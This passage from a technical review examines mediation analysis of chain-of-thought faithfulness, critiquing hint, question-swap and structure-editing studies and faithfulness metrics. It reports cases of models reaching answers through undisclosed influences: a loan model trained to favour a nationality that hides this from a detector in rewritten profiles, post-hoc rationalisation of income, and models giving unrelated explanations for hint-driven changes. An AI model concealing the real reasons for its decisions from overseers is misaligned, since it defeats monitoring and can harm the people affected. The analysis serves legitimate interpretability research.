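The hint's score for the answer is a controlled direct effect on a logarithmic scale, for the one text that the model wrote. In a run whose closing sentence names A, the hint's score for that sentence would be negative, because the hint made the sentence less likely. Natural effects also depend on how often each kind of text occurs, which the scores don't measure.

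An analyst also cannot combine the scores into effects along longer routes. In ordinary linear models, Kundu and colleagues obtain the effect through a mediator by multiplying coefficients, which works because the outcome of one equation is an input to the next. AttriCoT's equations can't be chained this way because their outcome is a log-probability, while their input is the presence or absence of text. A score can show that removing sentence 3 would make sentence 7 less likely, but not what the model would have written instead of sentence 7 or how that would have changed the answer.

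Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open-weights reasoning models and five sets of questions. They removed up to a fifth of the available units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. AttriCoT's rankings almost always produced the largest falls. On GSM8K problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AttriCoT scored 231. The next-best method, which ranks sentences by how much removing them changes the distribution over all possible tokens, scored 196. Part of this lead arises because AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity that the test measures.

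The scores also suggest that the question still matters after the reasoning begins. Relative to all earlier units, the question's sentences scored high on average for the first units the model wrote, and lower as the reasoning developed. Their average score then rose again, usually peaking between 50 and 80 percent of the way through the output. Wei and colleagues think the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question, but they haven't tested this yet.

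## Effects measured with changed questions and added hints

Paul and colleagues gave models one version of a question with the reasoning for another, using original and rewritten questions, and recorded the answers. Zaman and Srivastava did the same using questions with and without an added hint. Both teams call their results natural direct and indirect effects, but the terms fit the hint study better.

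### Rewritten questions

Paul and colleagues scored answers by accuracy and defined the effects as

IE = average of Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)

DE = average of Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)

The first subscript is the question the model answers, and the second is the question its reasoning was written for. These effects are Pearl's natural effects with the sign reversed, so a positive value means a loss of accuracy.

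They used 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 175 questions about causal understanding. In the arithmetic problems they replaced the numbers automatically. For the other two sets they asked GPT-4 for a similar question with a different answer. The losses, in percentage points, were:

| | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
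|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.01 | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48 |

The two effects differ most for ChatGPT on arithmetic. Changing the numbers in the problem while keeping the old reasoning lowered its score by one point, while swapping the reasoning lowered it by 56.3 points. ChatGPT evidently took its answers from the reasoning. Worked arithmetic normally ends with the result, so copying the last line would be enough to produce these figures.

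GPT-4 had a much lower indirect effect on arithmetic, at 21.01. Paul and colleagues noticed that it often judged the supplied steps to be wrong and went on to write correct ones. Its answer then came after both the supplied reasoning and its own additions, so the mediator didn't stay fixed. The result is therefore closer to what a transplant of unfinished reasoning would measure.

On StrategyQA, GPT-4's indirect effect was far larger than ChatGPT's, and Paul and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reasons better over its steps. Much of the difference may come from accuracy alone. Suppose each model's answer depended entirely on its reasoning, and each reasoned equally well about the original questions and the rewritten ones, which have the opposite answers. ChatGPT answered 69.2 percent of the original questions correctly. With its reasoning about the rewritten questions swapped in, it would answer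 only 30.8 percent correctly, a loss of 38.4 points. GPT-4 answered 93.5 percent correctly, so it would lose 87 points. The measured losses are similar fractions of these figures, 40 percent for ChatGPT and 46 percent for GPT-4.

The same assumption implies a large interaction. Changing both the question and the reasoning should lower GPT-4's score by about 87 points, but its direct and indirect effects sum to 62.2. The other 25 points would arise only when both change together. This estimate is rough because Paul and colleagues reported no total effects. The assumption can't be exactly right for causal understanding, where the questions also have two possible answers. GPT-4's accuracy of 72.5 percent there implies a drop of 45 points when both change, but its direct effect alone was 48. The rewritten questions may therefore have been a little easier.

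The smaller differences in the table may also be noise. With 175 questions, each effect on causal understanding has a standard error of at least 3 points, so the difference between ChatGPT's 21.1 and 27.4 may be due to chance.

### Doubts about the scoring and the texts

Paul and colleagues don't state which answer they counted as right after a swap. It was probably the answer to the original question, because they treat a large indirect effect as a sign that the model uses its reasoning. A model that follows the new reasoning would lose accuracy only if the original answer still counted as right.

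However, the printed examples follow the opposite rule, with a tick for an answer that follows the supplied reasoning and a cross for one that doesn't. One question asks whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The supplied reasoning claims that the party is registered there and that people who live in England can vote there. Llama-3-70B answers yes and gets a tick, while GPT-4 answers no and gets a cross. If accuracy were computed from these marks, the model that follows its reasoning most closely would look the least affected.

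The reasoning about the Green Party makes false claims about the original question, whereas a natural effect requires reasoning written for a different question. A prompt in the appendix asks for "counterfactual" steps of this kind. The reasoning about Vulcan and Neptune does fit the definition of a natural effect. If texts like the one about the Green Party went into the averages, the published indirect effects measure edits to the reasoning, not natural effects.

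It is also unclear which model generated the reasoning. Paul and colleagues define natural effects as using reasoning from the model under test, but they write that GPT-4 generated the reasoning chains for the analysis. The two statements are consistent when GPT-4 is the model under test. A second set of results suggests that ChatGPT generated its own reasoning.

### Reasoning supplied by GPT-4

Paul and colleagues believed that only models with more than 100 billion parameters could write plausible reasoning without help, so for smaller models they supplied reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results controlled effects. That belief is out of date, since Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning from a model with 3 billion parameters.

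In the usual terminology, their controlled direct effect is a controlled direct effect averaged over questions, with a different text chosen for each question. Their "controlled indirect effect" is the effect of replacing one supplied text with another while keeping the question the same.

They also tested ChatGPT in this way, which allows a comparison with its natural effects:

| ChatGPT | Natural: indirect | Natural: direct | GPT-4's reasoning: indirect | GPT-4's reasoning: direct |
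|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.01 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

The two halves of the table differ enough to reverse the order of the effects on StrategyQA, though they should match if GPT-4 had written the reasoning in both conditions. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in the natural condition but much smaller than it with GPT-4's reasoning. Llama-2-70B differed in the opposite direction, with an indirect effect on StrategyQA of 12.1 in the natural condition and 24.1 with GPT-4's reasoning. A controlled figure is therefore a poor guide to the natural one, even for the same model and questions.

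Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from using their reasoning. On GSM8K, the plain Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 and a direct effect of 8.5, while the chat version, which was trained on human feedback, had 1.4 and 36.7. But Stable Vicuna-13B was also trained on human feedback, and it had an indirect effect of 45.1 and a direct effect of 2.4. ChatGPT's indirect effect on the same problems was even larger.

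They also found that the indirect effect shrinks as problems need more steps. For ChatGPT, it fell from 65.6 on two-step problems to 21 on six-step problems. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful. But problems with more steps are usually harder, and if a model gets fewer of them right to begin with, its accuracy can't fall as far.

### Hints and the probability of the hinted answer

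Zaman and Srivastava, who presented their study at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, compared each question with the same question plus a hint. Let x be the bare question, xₕ the hinted one, c and cₕ the model's reasoning for each, and p the probability of the hinted option. They define

NDE = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

NIE = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

These effects match Pearl's definitions. The model under test wrote both texts, and each comparison is made within one question. Because the model wrote its reasoning by greedy decoding, the averages are over questions, not over all the texts it might write for each question at an ordinary sampling temperature.

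The hint pointed to a random option other than the one the model had first chosen, so the hint was sometimes right. One example question was about what environment an Arizona desert used to be, given that scientists found fossilised wood there. The model first answered "desert", then switched to the hinted answer, "forest".

The main tests used three small models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gemma-3-4b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct). The questions came from StrategyQA and two school science sets, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. Zaman and Srivastava later added Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. They calculated 95 percent confidence intervals by bootstrapping, recomputing each average on 10,000 random redraws of the data.

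When the reasoning didn't mention the professor's hint, the interval for the indirect effect was above zero for every small model on every set of questions, for Llama-3.3-70B on both of its sets, and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. So a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, one question was about the kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, a model reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With metadata that pointed to "open", it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed, and therefore open.

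All eight examples of reasoning that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer, so a positive indirect effect is unsurprising. They measured the direct effect by putting the hint before reasoning that had already led to a different answer. More surprisingly, the probability of the hinted option often still rose. For gemma-3-4b-it on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, this direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect one.

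### Which runs entered the averages

Zaman and Srivastava don't say which runs they used for the mediation analysis. They wanted to explain how a hint changes the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, which implies that they kept only runs in which the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

In another part of the study, a language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Compared with human labels on 100 runs, its precision was 36 percent and its recall 31 percent. Most runs didn't acknowledge the hint, though, and the judge was usually right about those. The published rates imply that it labelled 86 runs as not acknowledging the hint, of which 11 had acknowledged it. If the mediation analysis relied on the judge, about 13 percent of its runs had acknowledged the hint but were labelled as not doing so. Since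 no run can contribute more than 1 to the average, these misclassified runs could add at most 0.13 to an indirect effect.

The mediation analysis seems to have identified silent reasoning by searching for hint-related words such as "professor", and may not have used the judge. On OpenbookQA with the professor's hint, the judge found 55 silent runs for Qwen-3-32B, but Zaman and Srivastava left this case out of the mediation results because every chain-of-thought contained hint-related words. This stricter filter makes the finding about silent reasoning more secure, but it also means that the finding can't be extended to Qwen-3-32B on those questions.

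Another exclusion affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose indirect effect under the professor's hint exceeded its direct effect on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. When the prompt included a hint, this model often wrote no reasoning or only repeated end-of-text tokens. For a different test, Zaman and Srivastava could use only 16 of its 150 silent runs on StrategyQA and 24 of 175 on OpenbookQA. If they also dropped the unusable runs from the mediation analysis, these two results rest on very few cases and leave out most of the runs in which the model reached the hinted answer without reasoning. The hint is most likely to have acted directly in those runs.

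### Metadata and black squares

Zaman and Srivastava attribute the larger direct effects of metadata hints, and the larger indirect effects of black squares, to how explicitly each hint gives the answer. Metadata states the answer outright, so the model can use it directly and write a justification afterwards, while the squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning.

The explanation is plausible, but the two results come from very different sets of questions. On ARC-Easy, gemma-3-4b-it switched to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions when the hint was in the metadata, and on only 69 when it was given by squares. The metadata figures therefore cover nearly the whole test, and the squares figures only the 3 percent of questions on which a weak hint was enough. The model may have been unsure about those questions, and its reasoning easy to change. Comparing the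 hints only on questions where both changed the answer would help separate the two explanations.

There are sometimes too few runs to draw any conclusion. With black squares, Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer on only six OpenbookQA questions, and resampling those six cases 10,000 times doesn't make the interval reliable.

Qwen-3-32B had negative indirect effects for metadata hints on both sets of questions. Given its reasoning from the hinted question, the model was less likely to choose the hinted option on the bare question than with its original reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may suppress implicit hints in models trained to reason. The hinted option was never the model's first choice, so its starting probability was at most 0.5 and probably often close to zero. If it starts at 0.02, the indirect effect can't fall below −0.02, although it could rise to 0.98, so even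 a reliably negative effect may be too small to matter.

For the professor's hint, all of the indirect effects on the summed probability of the other options were significant, but some of the direct effects were not. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that hinted reasoning can work by making the other options less likely as well as by making the hinted answer more likely, though some of the probability the other options lost may have gone to tokens that aren't options.

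### The missing total

Zaman and Srivastava subtract the same baseline, p(x, c), in both effects, so both are pure effects and need not sum to the total. Suppose the baseline is 0.05, either the hint or the hinted reasoning alone raises the probability to 0.35, and the two together raise it to 0.95. Both effects are then 0.30, but the total is 0.90. The remaining 0.30, a third of the total, arises only when the hint and the hinted reasoning act together, so the two equal effects don't imply that half of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning.

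Keeping only runs in which the answer switched makes such cases more common, because a hint that changes the answer only in combination with the reasoning still passes the filter. The study doesn't report a total effect, although the missing average, p(xₕ, cₕ), is just the probability the model gave the hinted option in those runs.

The shared baseline makes it easier to compare the direct and indirect effects, because it cancels when the indirect effect is subtracted from the direct one, leaving p(xₕ, c) − p(x, cₕ). To test which effect is larger, it is better to calculate this difference for each question than to check whether the two effects' confidence intervals overlap.

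The opposite kind of interaction also seems to occur. On StrategyQA with the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava replaced gemma-3-4b-it's silent reasoning with an ellipsis while leaving the hint in the question, and none of its 83 answers changed. Yet the indirect effect on the same set was above zero, meaning that the hinted reasoning made the hinted answer more likely when the hint was absent, even though the model did not need that reasoning when the hint was present.

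### An earlier test of a misleading hint

When Bao and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to the instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo and kept the reasoning it had written without the suggestion, they measured a natural direct effect on accuracy, although they didn't use that name. In another condition they supplied the dataset's own correct reasoning, which gives a controlled direct effect:

| Change in accuracy from the hint | Model's own reasoning | Correct reasoning from the dataset |
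|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.554 | −0.570 |
| Multiplication | −0.042 | −0.154 |
| GSM8K | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | −0.017 | −0.132 |

On multiplication and ProofWriter, the hint lowered accuracy far more when the reasoning was correct. This may be partly because correct reasoning had raised accuracy, from 0.454 to 0.642 on multiplication and from 0.520 to 0.782 on ProofWriter, so there were more right answers for the hint to change.

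On addition, putting random digits into the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 0.018, while the hint lowered it by 0.554. GPT-3.5-Turbo apparently added the numbers without using its written steps. This fits a result in the first version of the paper, *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). On sums of six-digit numbers, 64.8 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses and 74.4 percent of GPT-4's combined wrong steps with a right answer.

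On GSM8K the hint had no detectable direct effect, which Bao and colleagues count as evidence that the model reasons in a causal chain. But they never had the model write its reasoning with the hint in the prompt, so they didn't measure the indirect or total effect. The hint could have changed many answers by changing the reasoning without their experiment detecting it.

### Structures that determine the answer

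In *Breaking the Chain*, the question never changes. The researchers had twelve models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, write a structured intermediate result before answering. They chose four tasks in which the structure alone determines the right answer:

- RiceChem: fill in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer, then give a grade equal to the number of items met.
- AVeriTeC: answer yes-or-no questions about a claim, then decide whether the evidence supports it.
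- TabFact: write a formal query that checks a statement against a table, then give the query's result.
- CRUXEval: trace a short program line by line, then give its output.

In one example, a program adds one to its input to get y, then doubles y. For an input of 3, the trace shows that y is 4, so the output is 8. The researchers changed the trace to make y equal 7. A model that follows the trace should now answer 14.

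They measured how often the answer matched the model's own structure, how often it matched the altered structure, and how often the same case passed both tests. Averaged over the twelve models, the rates were:

| | Before the change | After the change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

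The researchers' main measure is the gap between the "before" and "both" rates, which they read as a sign that models ignore changes. This gap can be positive even when the change doesn't lower the match rate, because matching both times is harder than matching once. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 32B matched its own structure in 85 percent of cases and the altered one in 86 percent, but it still had a gap of 10 points. On TabFact, answers matched the structure more often after the change. From before to after the change, the match rate fell by an average of 6 points on RiceChem, 15 on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval.

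Some individual drops are much larger. On CRUXEval, the rate for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, fell from 0.74 to 0.17, while the rate for the smallest, Qwen-3 1.7B, stayed at 0.26. The researchers think strong code models work out the answer from the program without using the trace. The altered trace also contradicts itself, because it still shows an input of 3. A model could recover the right output from that line, much as gpt-oss-20b seemed to recover sums from earlier numbers.

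These quantities are controlled because the experimenters choose the structure instead of letting a second question produce it. Like the effects of other edits made under a single question, they are neither controlled direct effects nor natural indirect effects.

A natural version would be easy to run. Given an input of 6, the same program produces a trace in which y is 7. Placing that whole trace after the question about an input of 3 would test the same number with a trace that doesn't contradict itself. The average change in answers over many such pairs would be a natural indirect effect.

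The researchers link their design to Pearl's front-door criterion, a method for finding a cause's effect on an outcome when hidden factors influence both. The criterion requires the mediator, here the chain-of-thought, to carry the whole effect, but in their setup the model also sees the question when it answers. This mismatch doesn't affect the results, because the researchers intervene on the structure directly and so don't need the criterion.

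Most models also followed an alteration to a correct structure more often than a correction to a wrong one. This difference may partly reflect difficulty, because corrections were possible only where the model had built the structure wrongly, and so came from cases that were harder for it.

In another experiment, the model passed its structure to a program that computed the answer. The gap between the "before" and "both" rates then fell below 0.03 in most cases. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the difficulty of the computation. But the program receives only the structure, so the question can no longer affect the answer directly, and the gap would close whether the models had been miscalculating or relying on the question. Miscalculation is a weak explanation on AVeriTeC, where the verdict depends on at most seven yes-or-no answers, and on CRUXEval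 the researchers themselves prefer the explanation that the models relied on the question.

Instructions made less difference. The strongest instruction told models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised the rate of passing both tests from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that followed altered structures raised the RiceChem rate to 0.73, but the AVeriTeC rate was 0.29, no better than before training.

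### Comparing the results

The four studies changed different things and measured the results on different scales:

| | What changes | Source of the reasoning | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | The question and its right answer, or the reasoning | The model itself or GPT-4 | Accuracy |
| Zaman and Srivastava | A hint in the question, or the reasoning | The model itself | Probability of the hinted option |
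| Bao and colleagues | The instruction, or the reasoning | The model itself or the dataset, sometimes altered | Accuracy |
| *Breaking the Chain* | The structure only | The model itself, then altered by the researchers | Match between answer and structure |

Effects from different rows can't be ranked by size. A direct effect of 22 points for GPT-4 on rewritten questions and one of 0.22 for a hint would look alike but reflect different behaviour. Rewriting the question, unlike adding a hint, changes the right answer, so a model that departs from the old reasoning may be adapting to the new question.

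Results are easiest to compare on StrategyQA, which both Paul and colleagues and Zaman and Srivastava used. Its questions have only two possible answers, so a fall in the probability of one is nearly the same as a rise in the probability of the other, and the difference in scale matters less. The studies still used different contrasts and models, and they selected runs differently, since Zaman and Srivastava kept only questions on which the hint had worked.

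Comparisons within a study are safer if the models answered the same questions and the comparison accounts for their accuracy. These comparisons apply only to models released in 2025 or earlier. Among the models with published natural effects, only Qwen-3-32B ran in a thinking mode, so there is little basis for extending the results to models that reason at length before they answer.

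## What direct and indirect effects show about faithfulness

A simple proposal defines faithfulness by these effects: reasoning is faithful if the question influences the answer only through the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break this down into three requirements for a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A:

- sufficiency: the reasoning leaves a reader with little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low;
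- completeness: the prompt tells a reader of the reasoning almost nothing more about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is near zero;
- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Completeness is meant to capture full mediation, in which the answer's probabilities depend only on the chain-of-thought. Every controlled direct effect is then zero, and so is the natural direct effect. The model in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the hint still raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.25 when the A-reasoning is held fixed.

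A model can meet the third requirement without any mediation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 finding from New York University that strings of dots could replace a readable chain-of-thought. If a model writes the same dots for every question, the indirect effect through the text is exactly zero, because the dots carry no information about the question. Deleting them could still lower accuracy, because the model uses the extra tokens for computation in its activations.

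The formula for completeness can also give misleading results when applied to ordinary runs. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. The prompt then adds no information beyond the reasoning, even if the model ignores that reasoning and answers from the question alone.

Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and measuring how much the answer's probabilities change. But the reasoning tokens can still attend to the prompt, so their activations may carry a hint that isn't stated in the text. The test therefore treats these activations as part of the mediator. Doing so in the earlier example reduced the natural direct effect from 0.19 to 0.028.

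They prefer a measure based on gradients. It calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's vector, then divides the prompt's total by the total for all tokens. This picks up influence that passes through the activations, but the score also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reasoning. If every token matters equally and we ignore the answer's own tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens scores 25 percent with 300 tokens of reasoning and 12.5 percent with 700.

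To validate their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, while a measure based on hiding the reasoning ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, a meaningless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

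### The share of the effect that is indirect

Few models will show no direct effect at all, so it is tempting to grade them by the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the worked example this is 69 percent with the pure indirect effect and 65 percent with the total indirect effect. The two versions are close here, but some of the other cases from the worked example give very different results:

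| | Total effect | Share with pure indirect effect | Share with total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.54 | 69% | 65% |
| Hint makes the model suspicious | 0.05 | −300% | −280% |
| Answering B requires both the hint and B-reasoning | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Either the hint or B-reasoning is enough | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the share is −300 percent, which can't be interpreted as a degree of anything. In the last two rows, the share is either 0 or 100 percent, depending on which effect includes the interaction.

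A small total effect also makes the indirect effect's share unstable. On causal understanding, Paul and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0.6 points and a direct effect of 0.1 for Stable Vicuna-13B. They used GPT-4's reasoning and reported no total effect, but if we use the sum of the two effects as the total, the share is 86 percent. With 175 questions, 0.6 points is about one answer, and one more changed answer in the direct effect would lower the share to 47 percent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the indirect effect was −2.3 points and the direct effect was 8.6, so the share would be −37 percent.

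*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) avoids negative shares by dividing information instead of effects. It splits the predictive information in a response into a faithful share, which the meaning of the earlier text supports, and an unfaithful share, which comes from elsewhere. These amounts can't be negative, but they also don't show the direction of an influence. If a hint pushed the model towards B directly and away from B through its reasoning, it would count as informative on both routes, and the shares wouldn't show that the two influences nearly cancelled.

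Publishing the four averages behind the effects is safer, because readers can calculate any effect or share from them and see when a share would be meaningless.

### A true account can go with a large direct effect

Suppose someone asks a model which language most people in Paris speak. The model writes that Paris is in France, where most people speak French, and answers "French". If an experimenter changes Paris to Madrid in the question but keeps the written reasoning, a competent model will probably answer "Spanish". The direct effect is then close to 1 and the indirect effect close to 0. Yet the original reasoning may correctly describe the facts that led the model to "French". On an easy question, the model can determine both the written reasoning and the answer as soon as it has read the question.

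A large direct effect doesn't show whether the chain-of-thought is true, because the effects would be the same if the text were made up. It does show that an overseer can't assume the chain-of-thought mentions every influence on the answer. An unmentioned influence is harmless in the Paris and Madrid example, but not when it is an applicant's nationality.

Full mediation isn't clearly desirable either. If the question had no direct effect on the answer, a model would have to answer that people in Madrid speak French whenever its reasoning reached that conclusion. It also couldn't check its reasoning against the question, so every mistake in the reasoning would carry through to the answer.

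Zaman and Srivastava don't think a chain-of-thought is automatically unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. They distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't match how the model reached its answer, from incomplete reasoning, which matches but leaves things out. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to compress it. People also leave things out when they explain their own decisions.

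To separate the two, Zaman and Srivastava used their repeated samples of each hinted question. If n runs switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability that k of the n runs include at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They reason that more samples should turn up a mention if the model merely tends to leave the hint out, but not if its reasoning is truly unfaithful. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, the probability was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the other two small models. With metadata or black squares, taking more samples made little difference.

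These curves are weaker evidence than they look. If 13 percent of runs mention the hint, 16 samples will include at least one mention 89 percent of the time, but someone who reads a single run will still find no mention 87 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the mentions were luck, the curves for the other hints would rise in a similar way. But if one run in a thousand mentioned the black squares, 16 samples would include a mention less than 2 percent of the time, and that curve would still look flat. A rising curve shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but not how it reached its answers in the runs that don't mention it.

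Two of their tests also conflict on the black squares. The flat curve counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, yet the squares were the hints that affected the answer mainly through the reasoning. The results are compatible if we distinguish whether the text mentions the squares' influence from whether that influence passes through the text.

### A large indirect effect can go with a false account

The clearest case is an experiment that removed the direct route altogether. *Do models say what they learn?*, the 2025 post that reported the loan experiment, describes this earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, which also involved loan decisions. Their model first rewrote an applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, a rule enforced by a detector. It then decided on the loan from the rewritten profile alone. After training that rewarded it for favouring one nationality, the model wrote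 flattering profiles for applicants of that nationality and unflattering ones for the others.

The original application could affect the decision only through the rewritten profile, so mediation was complete by design. The profile also determined the decision, and changing it would have changed the decision. The profile would therefore meet all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, even though it concealed the real reason for the decision.

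Similarly, in the loan model that wrote ordinary reasoning, most of the effect of nationality passed through reasoning that never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of responses after training, compared with 42.8 percent before, usually in a summary of the application.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for approving applicants who spent more than they earned and rejecting those who didn't. The model did discuss income in its reasoning, but used it to support whichever decision it made. It described a surplus of $90 a year as leaving very little room for more debt, and a deficit of $940 as not significant. Someone reading one application at a time might accept either argument, because the pattern is obvious only when the two are compared.

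A large indirect effect also does not mean that the model needed to reason. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports that the nationality model followed its rule 99.5 percent of the time when it reasoned and 73.6 percent when forced to answer without reasoning, or 81.3 percent with a prompt that asked only for the recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and that the model can do the work internally most of the time. But if half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost a good part of its ability when it could not reason.

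Text can also help a model without being correct. Quanta Magazine describes work from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task.

A model's later explanations are no more reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes 45,000 samples in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, which reliably changed their answers. In 30,000 follow-up samples, the researchers asked the models to explain the changes. For the most extreme hints, the models failed to disclose the hint more than 90 percent of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead. Activation patterns associated with flattery and deception were strongly active while the models gave these explanations.

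The paper describes this as a refusal to disclose. But the model may not know what changed its answer, since the models that Napa and colleagues tested could hardly tell when someone had altered their reasoning. A pattern that researchers have labelled "deception" therefore doesn't prove an intention to hide anything. The hint was also written out in the reasoning, so anyone who read the full text could have seen it. The result matters most for users who see only the explanation the model gives afterwards.

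Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written reasoning isn't enough by itself. Zaman and Srivastava, who chose their own title in reply, write that Barez and colleagues value reasoning as a way to communicate and to spot unwanted behaviour, but want researchers to verify it with causal methods that tie it to the model's internal workings.

Mediation analysis is one causal method, but it isn't enough to establish faithfulness. The loan model would pass it, because the text of its reasoning had a large effect on its decisions. One could also change the reasons given in the text and see whether the answer changes. The loan model's reasoning cited income, expenses and job stability, but its decisions nearly always followed nationality, whatever the applicant's finances, so the reasons it cited had almost no effect of their own. Changing an applicant's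 income, for example, would almost never have changed the decision.

*SIFT* (2026), a paper on methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning, defines reasoning as faithful only if the computation it describes produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers approximate it, for example by planting a decisive cue that the written reasoning leaves out, or by asking experts to audit the reasoning.

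### Training for a larger indirect effect

If models don't rely on their reasoning, developers can try to train them to. Paul and colleagues did this in 2024 with FRODO, a system of two small models. The first writes the reasoning and is trained to favour correct reasoning over reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer.

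Let s(r) be the score that the second model gives to the right answer after reading reasoning r. Part of its training rewards a large value of

s(correct reasoning) − s(misleading reasoning)

The misleading reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The printed formula for the loss would push this difference in the opposite direction, so it is presumably missing a minus sign. Another part of the training rewards the model for giving the wrong answer when it receives the wrong reasoning. Paul and colleagues call the difference an indirect effect, though it is the effect of swapping the reasoning while keeping the question the same.

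To test the result, they supplied reasoning from GPT-4 that led to a different answer and measured how much accuracy fell. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell 39.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter FRODO model and 32.2 points for the same model after ordinary training on written reasoning. It fell 34.6 points when FRODO was trained without the reward for following wrong reasoning. On QuaRel, another set of reasoning questions, accuracy fell only 2 points more with FRODO than with ordinary training.

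FRODO also raised the same 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StrategyQA to 82.1 percent, compared with 65.1 percent after ordinary training. Some of the larger fall may therefore have occurred because the model trained with FRODO started with more right answers.

These results show that the text became more influential, but not that it became a more accurate account of how the answer is reached. It is unclear what such accuracy would mean with two separate models. The first model writes the text before the second model answers, so the text can't describe the second model's reasoning and can only direct it to a conclusion. The training also discourages the second model from overriding bad reasoning, which would be a disadvantage if the first model made a mistake or someone tampered with the text. Paul and colleagues say that their causal measure doesn't evaluate a model's real internal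 reasoning.

Jia and colleagues kept writing and answering in one model. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They left the sampling and scoring alone and changed only how the model learns from the scores, in four ways:

- The update mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the change to the weights.
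- The gradient mask leaves that computation intact but doesn't let learning strengthen the attention from answer to prompt.
- CoT Gradient lets the weights learn directly only from the positions of the reasoning tokens.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction and trains the model to cope.

They first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. Most methods ended near 75 percent accuracy, which a model can reach by copying the guess alone. With standard training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. All four changes made the model mention them much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

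However, the reasoning counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the same number. When the guess is right, any reasoning that works out the correct answer also contains that number. A higher rate could therefore mean the model had started to write its answer in the reasoning, whether or not it said where the answer came from.

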